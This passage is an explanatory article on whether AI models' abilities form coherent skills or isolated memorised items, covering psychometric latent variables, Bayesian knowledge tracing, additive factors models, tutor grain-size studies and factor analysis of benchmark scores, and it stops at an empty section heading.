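# Do AI abilities generalise as coherent skills or as isolated items?

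## What it means for abilities to form skills or to stand alone

When an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, answers a question correctly, it may be using a skill that applies to thousands of other questions, or it may have learned only the answer to that question and its near copies. Researchers who study the coherence of AI abilities try to find out which explanation holds for which abilities. They take many of their methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits through tests, and some from tutoring software, which tracks what a student knows from one answer to the next.

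Whether abilities form skills or stand alone matters because nobody can test an AI model on everything its users will ask of it. A developer who publishes a mathematics score wants readers to infer something about how the model will do on problems outside the test. Safety evaluators face the same problem, and many of them describe a scene to a language model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that treating the replies as a measure of safety assumes both that they match what the same model does when it acts through software tools and that its conduct in some real situations carries over to others. The paper is about propensities, or what a model tends to do, while most tests measure capabilities, or what it succeeds at when it tries, but both kinds of evaluation have to draw conclusions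 about untested cases from tested ones.

How risky that step is depends on where the untested cases come from. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish generalisation from extrapolation. An evaluator generalises when she uses a score on a sample of questions to estimate the score on the pool it was drawn from. The estimate is sound if the sample is random, large and independent of the AI model, even if the model has no underlying skill. For example, a model that had memorised four-fifths of the pool would score about 80% on a fresh random sample. An evaluator extrapolates when she uses a score on one test to predict scores on other tests, which random sampling does not justify. She needs reason to think that whatever produced the successes on one test will also operate on the other, either because both tests draw on a shared skill or, failing that, because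 the two scores have correlated in similar AI models.

Such grounds can be missing even when the names of the tests suggest them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared scores on commonsense tests with scores on tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a speaker means. Commonsense scores correlated positively with scores on false-belief tasks and on a task called TRIP, and less consistently with scores on sarcasm tasks. For presuppositions and indirect requests, no positive correlation remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An AI model's rank differed by six places on average between a commonsense test and a downstream task.

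### Items, skills, benchmarks and latent variables

An *item* is one test question or task with its own score. A *benchmark* is a standard set of items with a rule for scoring them, usually with a public ranking of the results.

A *skill* is a capacity that several items draw on, so that having it raises success on all of them. Education researchers use the broader term "knowledge component", which *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026), following Koedinger, Corbett and Perfetti, defines as a unit of cognitive function that a learner acquires and an observer infers from performance on related tasks. LearnLab's *Knowledge component*, a reference page for researchers on learning, includes facts, concepts and even wrong rules, such as "if angles look equal, conclude that they are equal". A student with that rule passes some geometry items and fails others in a pattern that a teacher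 can predict, so an ability can be coherent without being correct.

Few items need only one skill. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) discusses a puzzle in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit and the reader must say whom a later pronoun refers to. Besides resolving the pronoun, the reader must understand "because" and know something about councils and protests. Psychometricians record such requirements in a *Q-matrix*, a table that states which skills each item requires. Listing a skill in the table does not make it real. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers suspected that labels such as "reasoning" and "common sense" involve the jingle fallacy, a psychometric term for the error of equating two unrelated things because they share a name.

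Nobody observes a skill directly, which makes it a *latent variable*: a quantity that an analyst infers from answers. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, reviews several formal definitions, of which the most common is local independence. Write Y₁ to Yₖ for the results on k items and η for the latent variable or variables. Then

P(Y₁, …, Yₖ | η) = P(Y₁ | η) × … × P(Yₖ | η).

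Results on the items are associated only because they depend on the latent variable η. Among test-takers with the same η, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. If some association remains, the analyst has left out a latent variable. Under this definition, η could be a working part of the test-taker or a convenient summary of many scores.

### Three senses of "coherent"

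Claims that AI abilities are coherent, or are not, can mean any of three things.

*Covariation across AI models* means that models that do well on one item also do well on others. An analyst needs scores from many models to see it.

*Transfer* means that training on some items improves performance on others. Showing it requires an experiment. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) includes transfer in its definition of a skill, which is a unit of behaviour with its own data, where training on part of the data improves results on the rest.

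*Consistency within an AI model* means that the model either succeeds on all the items that need a given skill or fails on all of them. You can check it with a single model and a good set of items.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. Treating it that way often does little harm with people, but even in people covariation can occur without transfer. In the experiment reported in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, participants practised a demanding memory exercise. Their scores before training correlated strongly with two measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but practice did not raise those measures. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises an analysis of 87 studies with the same pattern: training improved the practised tasks by about 0.8 standard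 deviations, other memory tasks by about 0.3, and tests closer to intelligence by less than 0.1. Among AI models, the developer's resources are an obvious common cause of covariation. A developer with more computing power and more text gets better results in both chemistry and French, whether or not chemistry helps with French.

Transfer can also occur without covariation. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to write questions in Spanish. Adding English question-writing and question-answering in both languages gave a 4.1% lower error measure than training on Spanish question-writing alone, even with a quarter as much Spanish question-writing data. If ten developers had equal budgets, and half spent nearly everything on Spanish and half on English, training in each language would slightly improve the other, but the two scores would correlate negatively across the ten models.

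Consistency is the sense closest to what people mean by "having" a skill, and covariation does not guarantee it. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a re-creation of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, made by following the original recipe with new images. The image classifiers kept their order but did 11% to 14% worse. Rankings alone would have suggested a coherent skill, even though every classifier did worse on kinds of pictures it had seemed to master. Psychology has a similar gap between the group and the individual. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, discusses the view that a latent variable may explain why people's scores differ without playing a causal role inside any one of them.

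A short exam can establish whether a person understands a concept consistently. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which shows in their answers. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. If AI models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, the same questions are no longer a reliable test. The team asked seven AI models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then failed at 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example of a concept they had just defined correctly. All seven models date from early 2025 or before,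 so these rates can't be assumed to apply to current systems, but they do show that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it.

Addition problems can illustrate the remaining combinations. Training on some of them may raise success on the others from 40% to 60%, which is transfer, but the AI model is still inconsistent. An AI model that has stored the answer to every sum of two three-digit numbers is perfectly consistent without any transfer between sums. And if every AI model in a study passes every addition item, each one is consistent, but covariation can't be measured because the scores do not vary.

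### Two tables with the same totals

Suppose four AI models, A to D, take six items. Items 1 to 3 need skill X, and items 4 to 6 need skill Y. In the tables, a 1 means a pass and a 0 means a failure. In the coherent table, two AI models have only skill X and two have only skill Y.

| Coherent | 1 (X) | 2 (X) | 3 (X) | 4 (Y) | 5 (Y) | 6 (Y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
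| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Passes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

In the scattered table, the passes ignore the skills.

| Scattered | 1 (X) | 2 (X) | 3 (X) | 4 (Y) | 5 (Y) | 6 (Y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
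| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Passes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

In both cases, a leaderboard would show a four-way tie at 50%, and a list of item difficulties would show six equally hard items. The average correlation between items is also the same, at −0.2. In the coherent table, the six pairs of items within a skill each have a correlation of +1, and the nine pairs across skills each have a correlation of −1. In the scattered table, two pairs have a correlation of +1, five have −1 and eight have 0.

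The two tables differ in how well they let an evaluator predict a missing result. In the coherent table, the result on item 1 determines the results on the other five. In the scattered table, an evaluator who sees an AI model get the same result on two items of a skill and expects that result on the third will be wrong all eight times. She would predict better if she noticed that items 2 and 4 always have the same result, as do items 3 and 5, and treated each pair as a new skill. But with four AI models, such matches can easily occur by chance, because there are only six ways for two of the four to pass. Testing whether the new skills are real requires a fifth AI model or held-out items, which the analyst keeps out of the fitting and uses only to check predictions.

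The tables bear on covariation and consistency. They contain no information on transfer, because nobody trained anything.

### Positions between the extremes

Few researchers think that AI abilities are either completely unified or completely isolated from one another. Researchers differ over *grain size*, or how finely to divide a subject into skills.

The coarsest view assumes one general ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) offers some support for this view. Its ability estimates from two sets of school science questions correlate at 0.99, and those from two years of a mathematics competition correlate at 0.80. Estimates from most of its ten pre-training benchmarks also correlate highly. The first two correlations are between similar tests, so they are weaker evidence for a general ability than the correlations across the pre-training benchmarks.

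Others expect several broad skills. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues took ten from a theory of human intelligence. They gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, an extreme case of the uneven profile that researchers call "jagged". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) instead extracts capabilities from AI models' benchmark scores. This approach is safer if the traits that explain AI models' behaviour differ from human ones, as one organiser of the Stanford workshop suspects.

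A finer division gives many narrow skills. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, mention one catalogue of 232 work activities and another of about 14,000 occupational skills. An AI model with narrow skills may still have broad abilities, because it may combine those skills. *Skill-Mix* (2023) considers AI models that handle combinations absent from their training data. A thousand skills can be combined in threes in about 166 million ways, so an AI model that combines skills freely can handle far more combinations than its training examples contain.

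Item-level memory is the extreme case of isolated abilities, in which a model answers each item only by remembering it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a correct answer may come from robust reasoning, a memorised pattern, or retrieval of something similar in the training data. Success on newly written items refutes the pure form of the item-level position. Its defenders can reply that the new items were near copies of old ones, and the dispute is then about how similar an item must be to count as a near copy.

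The table lists what each position predicts, assuming that a general ability or a skill is a working part of the AI model. If these terms only summarise differences in scores, the predictions in the rows on training, changed questions and the network don't follow.

| Evidence | One general ability | Several broad skills | Many narrow skills | Item-level memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between benchmark scores | High everywhere | Highest within a domain | High where benchmarks need the same mix of skills | Follow overlap with training data |
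| Item response models (predicting single answers) | Ability and item difficulty suffice | A few abilities beat one | Prediction needs a detailed Q-matrix | Only exposure to the item or a near copy helps |
| Skill labels | Add almost nothing | Coarse labels help | Fine labels help most | Do not help |
| Training on some items | Gains spread everywhere | Gains spread within a domain | Gains reach items that need the same skill | Gains stop at near copies |
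| Changed questions | Success survives if difficulty stays equal | Success survives within a domain | Success survives until the change calls for a new skill | Success drops as wording departs from training |
| Learning over training and inside the network | All tasks improve together, on shared machinery | Each domain improves as a block | Items that share a skill improve together | Items improve one by one, with repetition |

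Some rows separate the positions better than others. Broadly positive correlations fit the first three columns, and even the fourth if some AI models have memorised more than others. An analyst's assumptions can also affect the conclusion. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every score presupposes a theory of capability, and they applied several such theories to the same answers from seven AI models. When they added world knowledge to the list of skills, their estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now account for some of the failures in the statistical model.

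The answer can also differ from one set of abilities to another. Chen and colleagues divided three collections of text into candidate skills and estimated, for each pair, whether training on one helped with the other. When they divided a set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible links were present, much as if they had split the data at random. Legal texts divided by source had 3.9% of the possible links, which is close to complete independence. The third collection, divided by category of task, fell in between, at 42.7%.

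## How education research tests whether a skill is real

Tutoring software uses a list of skills to choose exercises. When a student gets an equation wrong, the program sets more exercises listed under the same skill, which helps only if those exercises share something the student can learn. Designers often guess wrong about this, so education researchers have developed ways to check a proposed skill against students' answers. Most of these checks work for any test-taker whose answers can be recorded.

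### Following one skill from answer to answer

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor for students learning Lisp, a programming language. The tutor contained several hundred rules for writing programs, and each step of an exercise required one of them. The tutor estimated the probability that a student had learned each rule and updated its estimates after each step. Researchers now call this method Bayesian knowledge tracing and usually cite a later paper, Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994).

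The method assumes that a student either knows a rule or does not, and never forgets a rule once learned. It uses four numbers for each rule:

- *prior mastery*, the probability that the student knows the rule before first using it in an exercise, for instance from reading;
- *learning rate*, the probability that a student who does not know the rule picks it up at one opportunity to use it;
- *guess*, the probability of a correct answer from a student who does not know the rule;
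- *slip*, the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does.

Suppose prior mastery is 0.4, guess is 0.2, slip is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.15. A correct answer can come from a student who knows the rule and does not slip, or from one who does not know it and guesses:

P(correct) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.

If the answer is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from knowledge:

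P(knows the rule | correct) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The student may also have learned the rule from the exercise itself, which adds 15% of the remaining 0.25:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875.

The chance of success on the next item that needs the rule is then

0.7875 × 0.9 + 0.2125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75.

After a wrong answer, the same steps give a mastery of about 0.22 and a 35% chance of getting the next item right. One answer moves the forecast from 48% to either 75% or 35%. An analyst can check that forecast against students' results on the next item. If that item needs a different skill, students who passed the first item will do worse than the method predicts, and students who failed it will do better.

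In this example, a second correct answer raises mastery to 0.952. The Lisp tutor counted a rule as mastered at 0.95 and set extra exercises until the student reached that level.

Corbett and Anderson first gave all the rules the same four values. Predicted and actual accuracy on 158 steps correlated at only 0.47. Letting the values differ from rule to rule raised the correlation to 0.85, but some rules still fitted badly, and they took this as a sign that they had defined the rules wrongly. For example, one rule had covered both simple lists and lists within lists, so they replaced it with separate rules. They then tested the revised set of 35 rules on 25 students, using values estimated from the earlier study. Predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.71 across 203 steps. That figure is better evidence than the 0.85, which came from fitting the values to the same answers they were meant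 to explain. It doesn't show how much of the improvement over 0.47 came from the new rules, because the values now varied by rule as well.

A quiz given after the lesson was less encouraging, because students who had needed more exercises to reach the mastery threshold did worse on it (a correlation of −0.44). The number of exercises should not have mattered, since all the students had reached the threshold. The quiz used a different coding environment, and students may have prepared for it differently, which could explain some of this. Corbett and Anderson also suggest that some students had learned a different rule from the intended one. With simple lists, a student can choose the right list-building function by looking only at the form of the inputs, but this rule fails when lists contain other lists. A tutor using only the early exercises would record these students as having the same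 skill as those who had learned the intended rule.

### Counting practice by skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing follows one skill at a time. The *additive factors model* handles items that need several skills, and it has become a common way to compare one list of skills with another. Pavlik, Eglington and Harrell-Williams (2020), in *Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, trace it back to item response theory, the family of statistical models that predict an answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The additive factors model builds the difficulty of an item out of the skills it needs and adds a term for practice. For student i and item j,

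ln( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = θᵢ + Σₖ qⱼₖ (βₖ + γₖTᵢₖ).

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. On the right,

- θᵢ is the student's general level;
- qⱼₖ is an entry in the Q-matrix, 1 if item j needs skill k and 0 if it does not;
- βₖ is how easy skill k is at the start;
- γₖ is how much each practice opportunity on skill k adds;
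- Tᵢₖ is the number of opportunities student i has already had to practise skill k.

Take an average student (θ = 0) and an item that needs one skill, with β = −0.4 and γ = 0.2. The chance of success is 40% on the first attempt, 65% after five practice opportunities and 83% after ten. The formula treats practice the same whether the student's earlier answers were right or wrong. A successor, performance factors analysis, counts successes and failures separately, and Pavlik and colleagues report that this change made the approach about as accurate as Bayesian knowledge tracing.

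An analyst can fill in T only after deciding which items share a skill. Grouping the items differently changes every count, and so changes the learning curve, which is the graph of errors against practice. The *learning-curve test* uses this curve to check the grouping. Errors should fall smoothly with practice if the items counted together share a skill, but the curve rises and falls irregularly if they are unrelated, because practice on some items does nothing for the others.

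Suppose the students in a geometry class all do six exercises on circles in the same order. In the "forward" exercises, they get a radius and calculate the area. In the "backward" ones, they get the area and find the radius, which takes a square root.

| Exercise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | forward | forward | backward | forward | forward | backward |
| Students in error | 40% | 30% | 60% | 22% | 16% | 45% |

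When "area of a circle" is treated as one skill, the errors run 40, 30, 60, 22, 16, 45, which does not look like learning. Errors fall steadily when forward exercises (40, 30, 22, 16) and backward exercises (60, 45) are treated as separate skills, so two skills fit the data better.

A smooth learning curve is weaker evidence for a single skill than a jagged one is against it. If each student had done the six exercises in a different random order, every position would have mixed forward and backward exercises in about the same proportion, and the class average would have been fairly smooth even with both kinds grouped as one skill. Averaging over many skills has a similar effect. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti et al., 2026) studies an app in which language models write both the skills and the exercises. In data from 366,127 practice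 opportunities, students' accuracy rose from about 73% to 85% across 18 opportunities on a skill. The curve closely follows a variant of the additive factors model, but it pools 51,437 skills, so it would look smooth even if many of them were badly defined. All eight statistical models compared in the paper use the same division into skills, so the comparison does not test that division. To test a particular skill, an analyst has to predict individual answers and see whether another grouping of the exercises predicts them better.

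### Searching for better skills

Cen, Koedinger and Junker automated that comparison in *learning factors analysis*. The search starts from a list of skills, usually written by an expert, and a set of features that might make some items harder, such as whether a circle problem runs backward. At each step, the program creates new versions of the Q-matrix by splitting a skill in two according to one of the features or merging two skills into one. It then refits the additive factors model, keeps the most promising versions and changes them again.

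Splitting a skill nearly always improves the fit, because the statistical model gains two more adjustable numbers, a β and a γ. The search therefore needs a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L,

where m is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of answers, and L is the probability that the fitted statistical model assigns to the answers students actually gave. Lower is better. With 10,000 answers, a split adds 2 × 9.21 ≈ 18.4 to the first term, so the program accepts it only if ln L rises by more than 9.2. Merging two skills saves the same 18.4 and passes if it costs less than that in fit.

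The circle example comes from a learning factors analysis of geometry data, which singled out backward problems on the area of a circle, where students seemed to have trouble applying the square root. The same difficulty appeared in a second data set, including in kinds of problem absent from the first. This is much better evidence for a skill than the original gain in fit, which was small.

However, Feng and Beck complain in *Back to the future* (2009) that this search had not produced dramatic improvements over skills written by hand. The search's results also depend on the statistical model it uses. In trials on simulated students, whose true skills the researchers had set, the additive factors model was consistently inaccurate when used to judge whether to accept a proposed improvement. Performance factors analysis did much better but still failed under some conditions.

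Some researchers go further and teach the new skill. *Going Beyond Better Data Prediction to Create Explanatory Models of Educational Data* (2017) describes a trial by Koedinger, Stamper and colleagues, who had found new skills by hand in a tutor's records and redesigned a unit around them. Half the students used the new unit and half used the old one. Judging by tests before and after, those with the new unit learned the targeted skills better. In *Closing the loop*, Liu and Koedinger ran a similar trial of an improvement discovered by learning factors analysis, and they regard better learning as the most rigorous test of such a discovery. The test is demanding, but it doesn't isolate the skill completely. Koedinger and Stamper's new unit also contained new exercises, and extra practice on hard material might have helped however the skills were defined.

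### One skill or seventy-eight?

Splitting or merging skills settles small questions about a list of skills. A series of studies on ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, examined the larger question of grain size, or whether analysts predict students' results best with one skill, a handful or dozens.

The tutor's main questions came from past papers of the Massachusetts state test for eighth-graders, who are about 13. In a single seven-hour session, an expert worked through about 300 of them and wrote down the skills each one needed, up to three per question. She listed 106 skills, and 78 of them occurred in the data for the main study. The researchers then grouped these into the state's 39 learning standards, the standards into five broad strands such as algebra and geometry, and the strands into a single skill, "math". In one question, students use the given perimeter of a triangle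 and a second, congruent triangle to find an unknown length. In the most detailed division, this question needs congruence, perimeter and equation-solving. In the five-skill division it needs geometry, measurement and algebra, though the state filed it under geometry alone in its own reports.

The labels were not obvious. Two mathematics teachers later labelled 50 of the questions using the same list of skills, and they both chose exactly the expert's labels for only 11.

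The tutor was useful for this research because it asked follow-up questions. A student who got a main question wrong had to answer a series of simpler ones, most of which needed only one skill. For the triangle question, the first follow-up tested congruence, the second perimeter and the third equation-solving. An analyst could then see which of the three skills had caused the mistake.

In *Using Mixed-Effects Modeling to Analyze Different Grain-Sized Skill Models* (2009), Feng, Heffernan and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of the four divisions, using a school year of tutor answers from 447 students. They used each model to predict every student's score on the May 2005 state test, counting only the 34 questions of the kinds the tutor could handle. If a question needed several skills, they used the student's probability of success on the hardest one. They repeated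 this with 474 students and the 2006 test. They measured error as the average gap between the predicted and actual scores, as a percentage of full marks.

They also tried two simpler forecasts. The first used the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, which gives each student one ability and each tutor question one difficulty. The second assumed that each student would get the same percentage right on the test as on the tutor's main questions.

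| Basis of the prediction | Error, 2005 | Error, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 skills | 12.09% | 14.70% |
| 39 skills | 12.41% | 15.10% |
| 5 skills | 12.85% | 19.14% |
| 1 skill | 13.00% | 19.37% |
| Rasch model (one ability) | 12.82% | 13.70% |
| Percent correct | 17.26% | 21.47% |

Of the four divisions, the finer ones gave better forecasts in both years. In 2005 the 78 skills and the 39 skills did about equally well (p = 0.21), and both reliably beat the coarser two. But going from one skill to 78 reduced the forecast error by only 0.3 of a mark out of 34. Little further improvement was possible, because when Feng and colleagues used one random half of the state test to predict the other half, they were still off by about 11%. In 2006 going from one skill to 78 reduced the error by about 1.6 marks.

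The Rasch model, which combines a single ability with item difficulties, did slightly worse than the 78-skill model in 2005, by a margin that could be chance (p = 0.10), and reliably better in 2006 (p = 0.03). The 78-skill model therefore beat the other divisions of the subject but never clearly beat the Rasch model, even though the Rasch forecast treated every question on the state test as equally hard. In 2006 the Rasch forecast was nearly six percentage points better than the one-skill forecast. Both assume a single ability, so the difference can't come from dividing the subject more finely. It may come from allowing for how hard each student's tutor questions had been.

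### What the controls rule out

Feng and colleagues tested whether any 78 labels would have done as well as the expert's, since a division into 78 skills has many more adjustable numbers than a division into one. They assigned the items to the 78 skills at random. The random version predicted the state test reliably worse than the real 78 skills, and worse than the 39 skills. It also fitted the tutor data worse. The expert's labels therefore carried real information about the items.

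The real labels could have done better than random ones merely because items with the same label tend to be equally hard, and random assignment scatters easy and hard items. In an earlier analysis of 497 students, *Using Mixed-Effects Modeling to Compare Different Grain-Sized Skill Models*, Feng, Heffernan and colleagues (2006) added a difficulty estimate for each item to the statistical models with 1, 5 and 78 skills. The 78-skill model was still the best and the one-skill model the worst, so difficulty alone does not explain the advantage. The estimates greatly improved the fit to the tutor data but did not improve the prediction of the state test, which shows why researchers check a statistical model on items outside the data they fitted it to.

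A second control removed the follow-up questions. With only the main questions from 2005, the error was 14.06% with five skills, 14.91% with one, 15.29% with 39 and 17.75% with 78. The finest division had gone from best to worst, and did worse than plain percent correct. When a student fails a question that needs three skills, the analyst can't tell which skill was missing, and with 78 skills there are few answers per skill to help identify it. In the 2006 data, removing the follow-ups raised the error with 78 skills to 16.91%, but this was still the lowest of the four. It is unclear why the two years differ, since the 2006 students had answered fewer main questions (51 on average, against 87), which should have made a fine division harder to estimate.

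The statistical model is also limited. It gives each student one starting level and one rate of learning, and it gives each skill an average difficulty and an average rate of learning for the whole group, so it cannot represent a student who is better than her classmates at geometry and worse at algebra. The comparison shows that fine labels describe the items better than coarse ones, but it can hardly test whether the labels also correspond to separate capacities that some students have and others lack.

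A Bayesian network keeps a separate probability of mastery for each student and each skill. Pardos, Feng and colleagues tried one on the same 447 students, in a paper in Heiner, Heffernan and Barnes's 2007 proceedings, *Workshop of Educational Data Mining*. In their network, a student must have all of an item's skills to answer it without guessing. The error was 25.46% with one skill, 18.70% with five, 12.05% with 39 and 13.75% with 106. The difference between the 39-skill and 106-skill versions was not significant (p = 0.83).

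The poor results for one and five skills are weaker evidence for the 39-skill division than they seem. In this network a student either has a skill or lacks it. With a single skill called "math" and dozens of answers, the network becomes nearly certain whether the student has it, and so forecasts that the student will get either about 95% or about 10% of the marks. Most students are somewhere in between. With 39 skills, the network can represent a middling student as having half of them, which would improve the forecast even if the skills were badly defined.

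Pardos and colleagues also examined the items their network predicted worst, and found one that was correctly labelled but still poorly predicted. On the 2005 state test, 87.3% of students correctly answered a question about a Venn diagram. In the tutor, students correctly answered only 18.2% of the questions with the same label. The state test was multiple choice, while the tutor required typed answers. On one of the tutor's questions, the most common answer was 126, but the correct answer was 130. That question came from the 2002 state test, where 126 was not among the choices and 70% of students answered correctly. Allowing different guess and slip values for the two formats cut the network's overall error by 0.77 percentage points.

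### Why finer is not always better

Feng and Beck call it a fallacy to assume that a finer division of skills must be better than a coarser one once there is enough data. A finer division can always draw distinctions that a coarser one misses, but it normally treats its skills as independent, so that practice on one does nothing for another. If students carry what they learn about perimeters over to areas, a division that separates the two will be wrong however much data the analyst collects. A division into one skill makes the opposite assumption, that practice on any item helps with all the others.

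This led them to ask whether different students need different divisions. They expected stronger students to transfer more, and so to fit a coarser division. In the strongest ASSISTments group, 106 skills did do worse than a single skill, with an average error of 3.25 marks against 2.67. But they couldn't get the 106-skill model to run for the two weaker groups, and 39 skills did best in all three groups. A comparison of two schools was a little more favourable to the hypothesis, since 39 skills clearly beat one and five at the weaker school, while grain size made no reliable difference at the stronger one. The idea that the right grain size depends on the test-taker is plausible, but these results give it only modest support.

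### Applying the comparison to AI models

An evaluator can test a proposed division of AI abilities into skills in the same way, using any benchmark whose items have skill labels. She uses the labels to fit a statistical model to the AI models' results on most of the items, then predicts their results on the held-out items. She repeats this with coarser labels, with finer labels, and with the same number of labels assigned at random. The results support the proposed division if it predicts performance on the held-out items better than all three alternatives.

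The coherent table given earlier, with three items for skill X and three for skill Y, illustrates the comparison. If the items are divided correctly, an AI model's results on two items of a skill always predict its result on the third. If all six items are treated as one skill, every AI model has the same total, so the evaluator can only forecast an even chance on every item. If each item is treated as a separate skill, no result helps predict another. The six items can be divided into two groups of three in nine other ways, and each group then contains two items of one skill and one of the other. Whenever an AI model gets the same result on two items in such a group, it gets the opposite result on the third, so an evaluator who forecasts a matching result is wrong every time.

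Real data will be less tidy, and the ASSISTments studies suggest some precautions. The comparison should include a statistical model with one ability and a difficulty for each item, since the fine skills failed to predict better than that model. It should let each AI model have its own profile of strengths, as cognitive diagnosis models do. Some items should need only one skill, because a failure on an item that needs several doesn't show which skill is missing. Held-out items should include formats that the fitted items did not use, because a skill label that predicts well only on multiple-choice items may reflect the format. The terms for practice can usually be left out, as an AI model does not normally learn from one test item to the next, and some other assumptions about human learners need checking before they are applied to neural networks. If Feng and Beck are right about students,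 the best division into skills may also differ between strong and weak AI models, so it is worth comparing divisions within each group before pooling the results.

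## How many factors appear in benchmark scores

To check a list of skills this way, an evaluator needs a record of every answer, but developers usually publish only one total per benchmark. Researchers who have only totals can use *factor analysis*, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few latent variables, or *factors*. Psychologists developed the method in the early twentieth century to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Studies of AI models have counted between one and eight factors, and much of the disagreement comes from the analysts' choices.

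### Splitting a score into factors

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. She rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that hard and easy benchmarks count equally. For AI model i and benchmark j, factor analysis then assumes

zᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + … + λⱼₖfᵢₖ + εᵢⱼ.

- zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score;
- fᵢ₁ to fᵢₖ are the AI model's levels on the k factors;
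- λⱼ₁ to λⱼₖ are the benchmark's *loadings*, which state how strongly its scores depend on each factor;
- εᵢⱼ is the *residual*, which covers both luck and anything that only this benchmark requires.

The residuals of different benchmarks must be uncorrelated, so the factors have to account for every correlation between benchmarks. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the correlation between benchmarks j and l is λⱼ₁λₗ₁ + … + λⱼₖλₗₖ. The analyst works out the loadings from the known correlations.

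Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.73, two reading benchmarks also correlate at 0.73, and each mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.55 with each reading benchmark. Two different sets of factor loadings reproduce these correlations.

| Benchmark | General | Contrast | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Geometry | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
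| Stories | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| News | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

With the general and contrast factors, algebra and geometry correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.73, while algebra and stories correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55. These factors describe one strong general ability, plus a tendency for some AI models to be better at mathematics and others at reading. The mathematics and reading factors describe two separate skills, each of which helps a little with the other subject, and no general ability. Both descriptions fit equally well, because turning the axes by 45 degrees, which statisticians call *rotation*, converts one into the other.

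The choice of rotation can therefore make a general factor appear or disappear. In the example, the general factor accounts for 64% of the variance in scores, but neither the mathematics factor nor the reading factor accounts for more than 37%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for frontier AI, warns about this effect in varimax, a popular rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated. When a strong general factor exists, varimax spreads it over several factors, so no single one represents it. Other rotations let the factors correlate, and a general ability then shows up as a correlation between the mathematics and reading factors.

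### Factors and principal components

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which looks similar but has no residual. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across AI models, and this sum includes some of the variation specific to single benchmarks. In the example, the first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance, compared with 64% for the general factor.

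An analyst can also count only the variance that the benchmarks share. The two factors explain 73% of each benchmark's variance (0.64 + 0.09), so the general factor accounts for 88% of the shared variance (0.64 / 0.73). The same data can thus yield 64%, 71% or 88% as the share explained by the leading dimension. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested 83 AI models on eight tests in Danish and report 75% for the first principal component and 93% for the first factor. Their first and second factors add up to 100%, so the 93% is probably a share of the shared variance. It is not comparable with the 75%, or with the percentages from most of the studies below.

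### Choosing the number of factors

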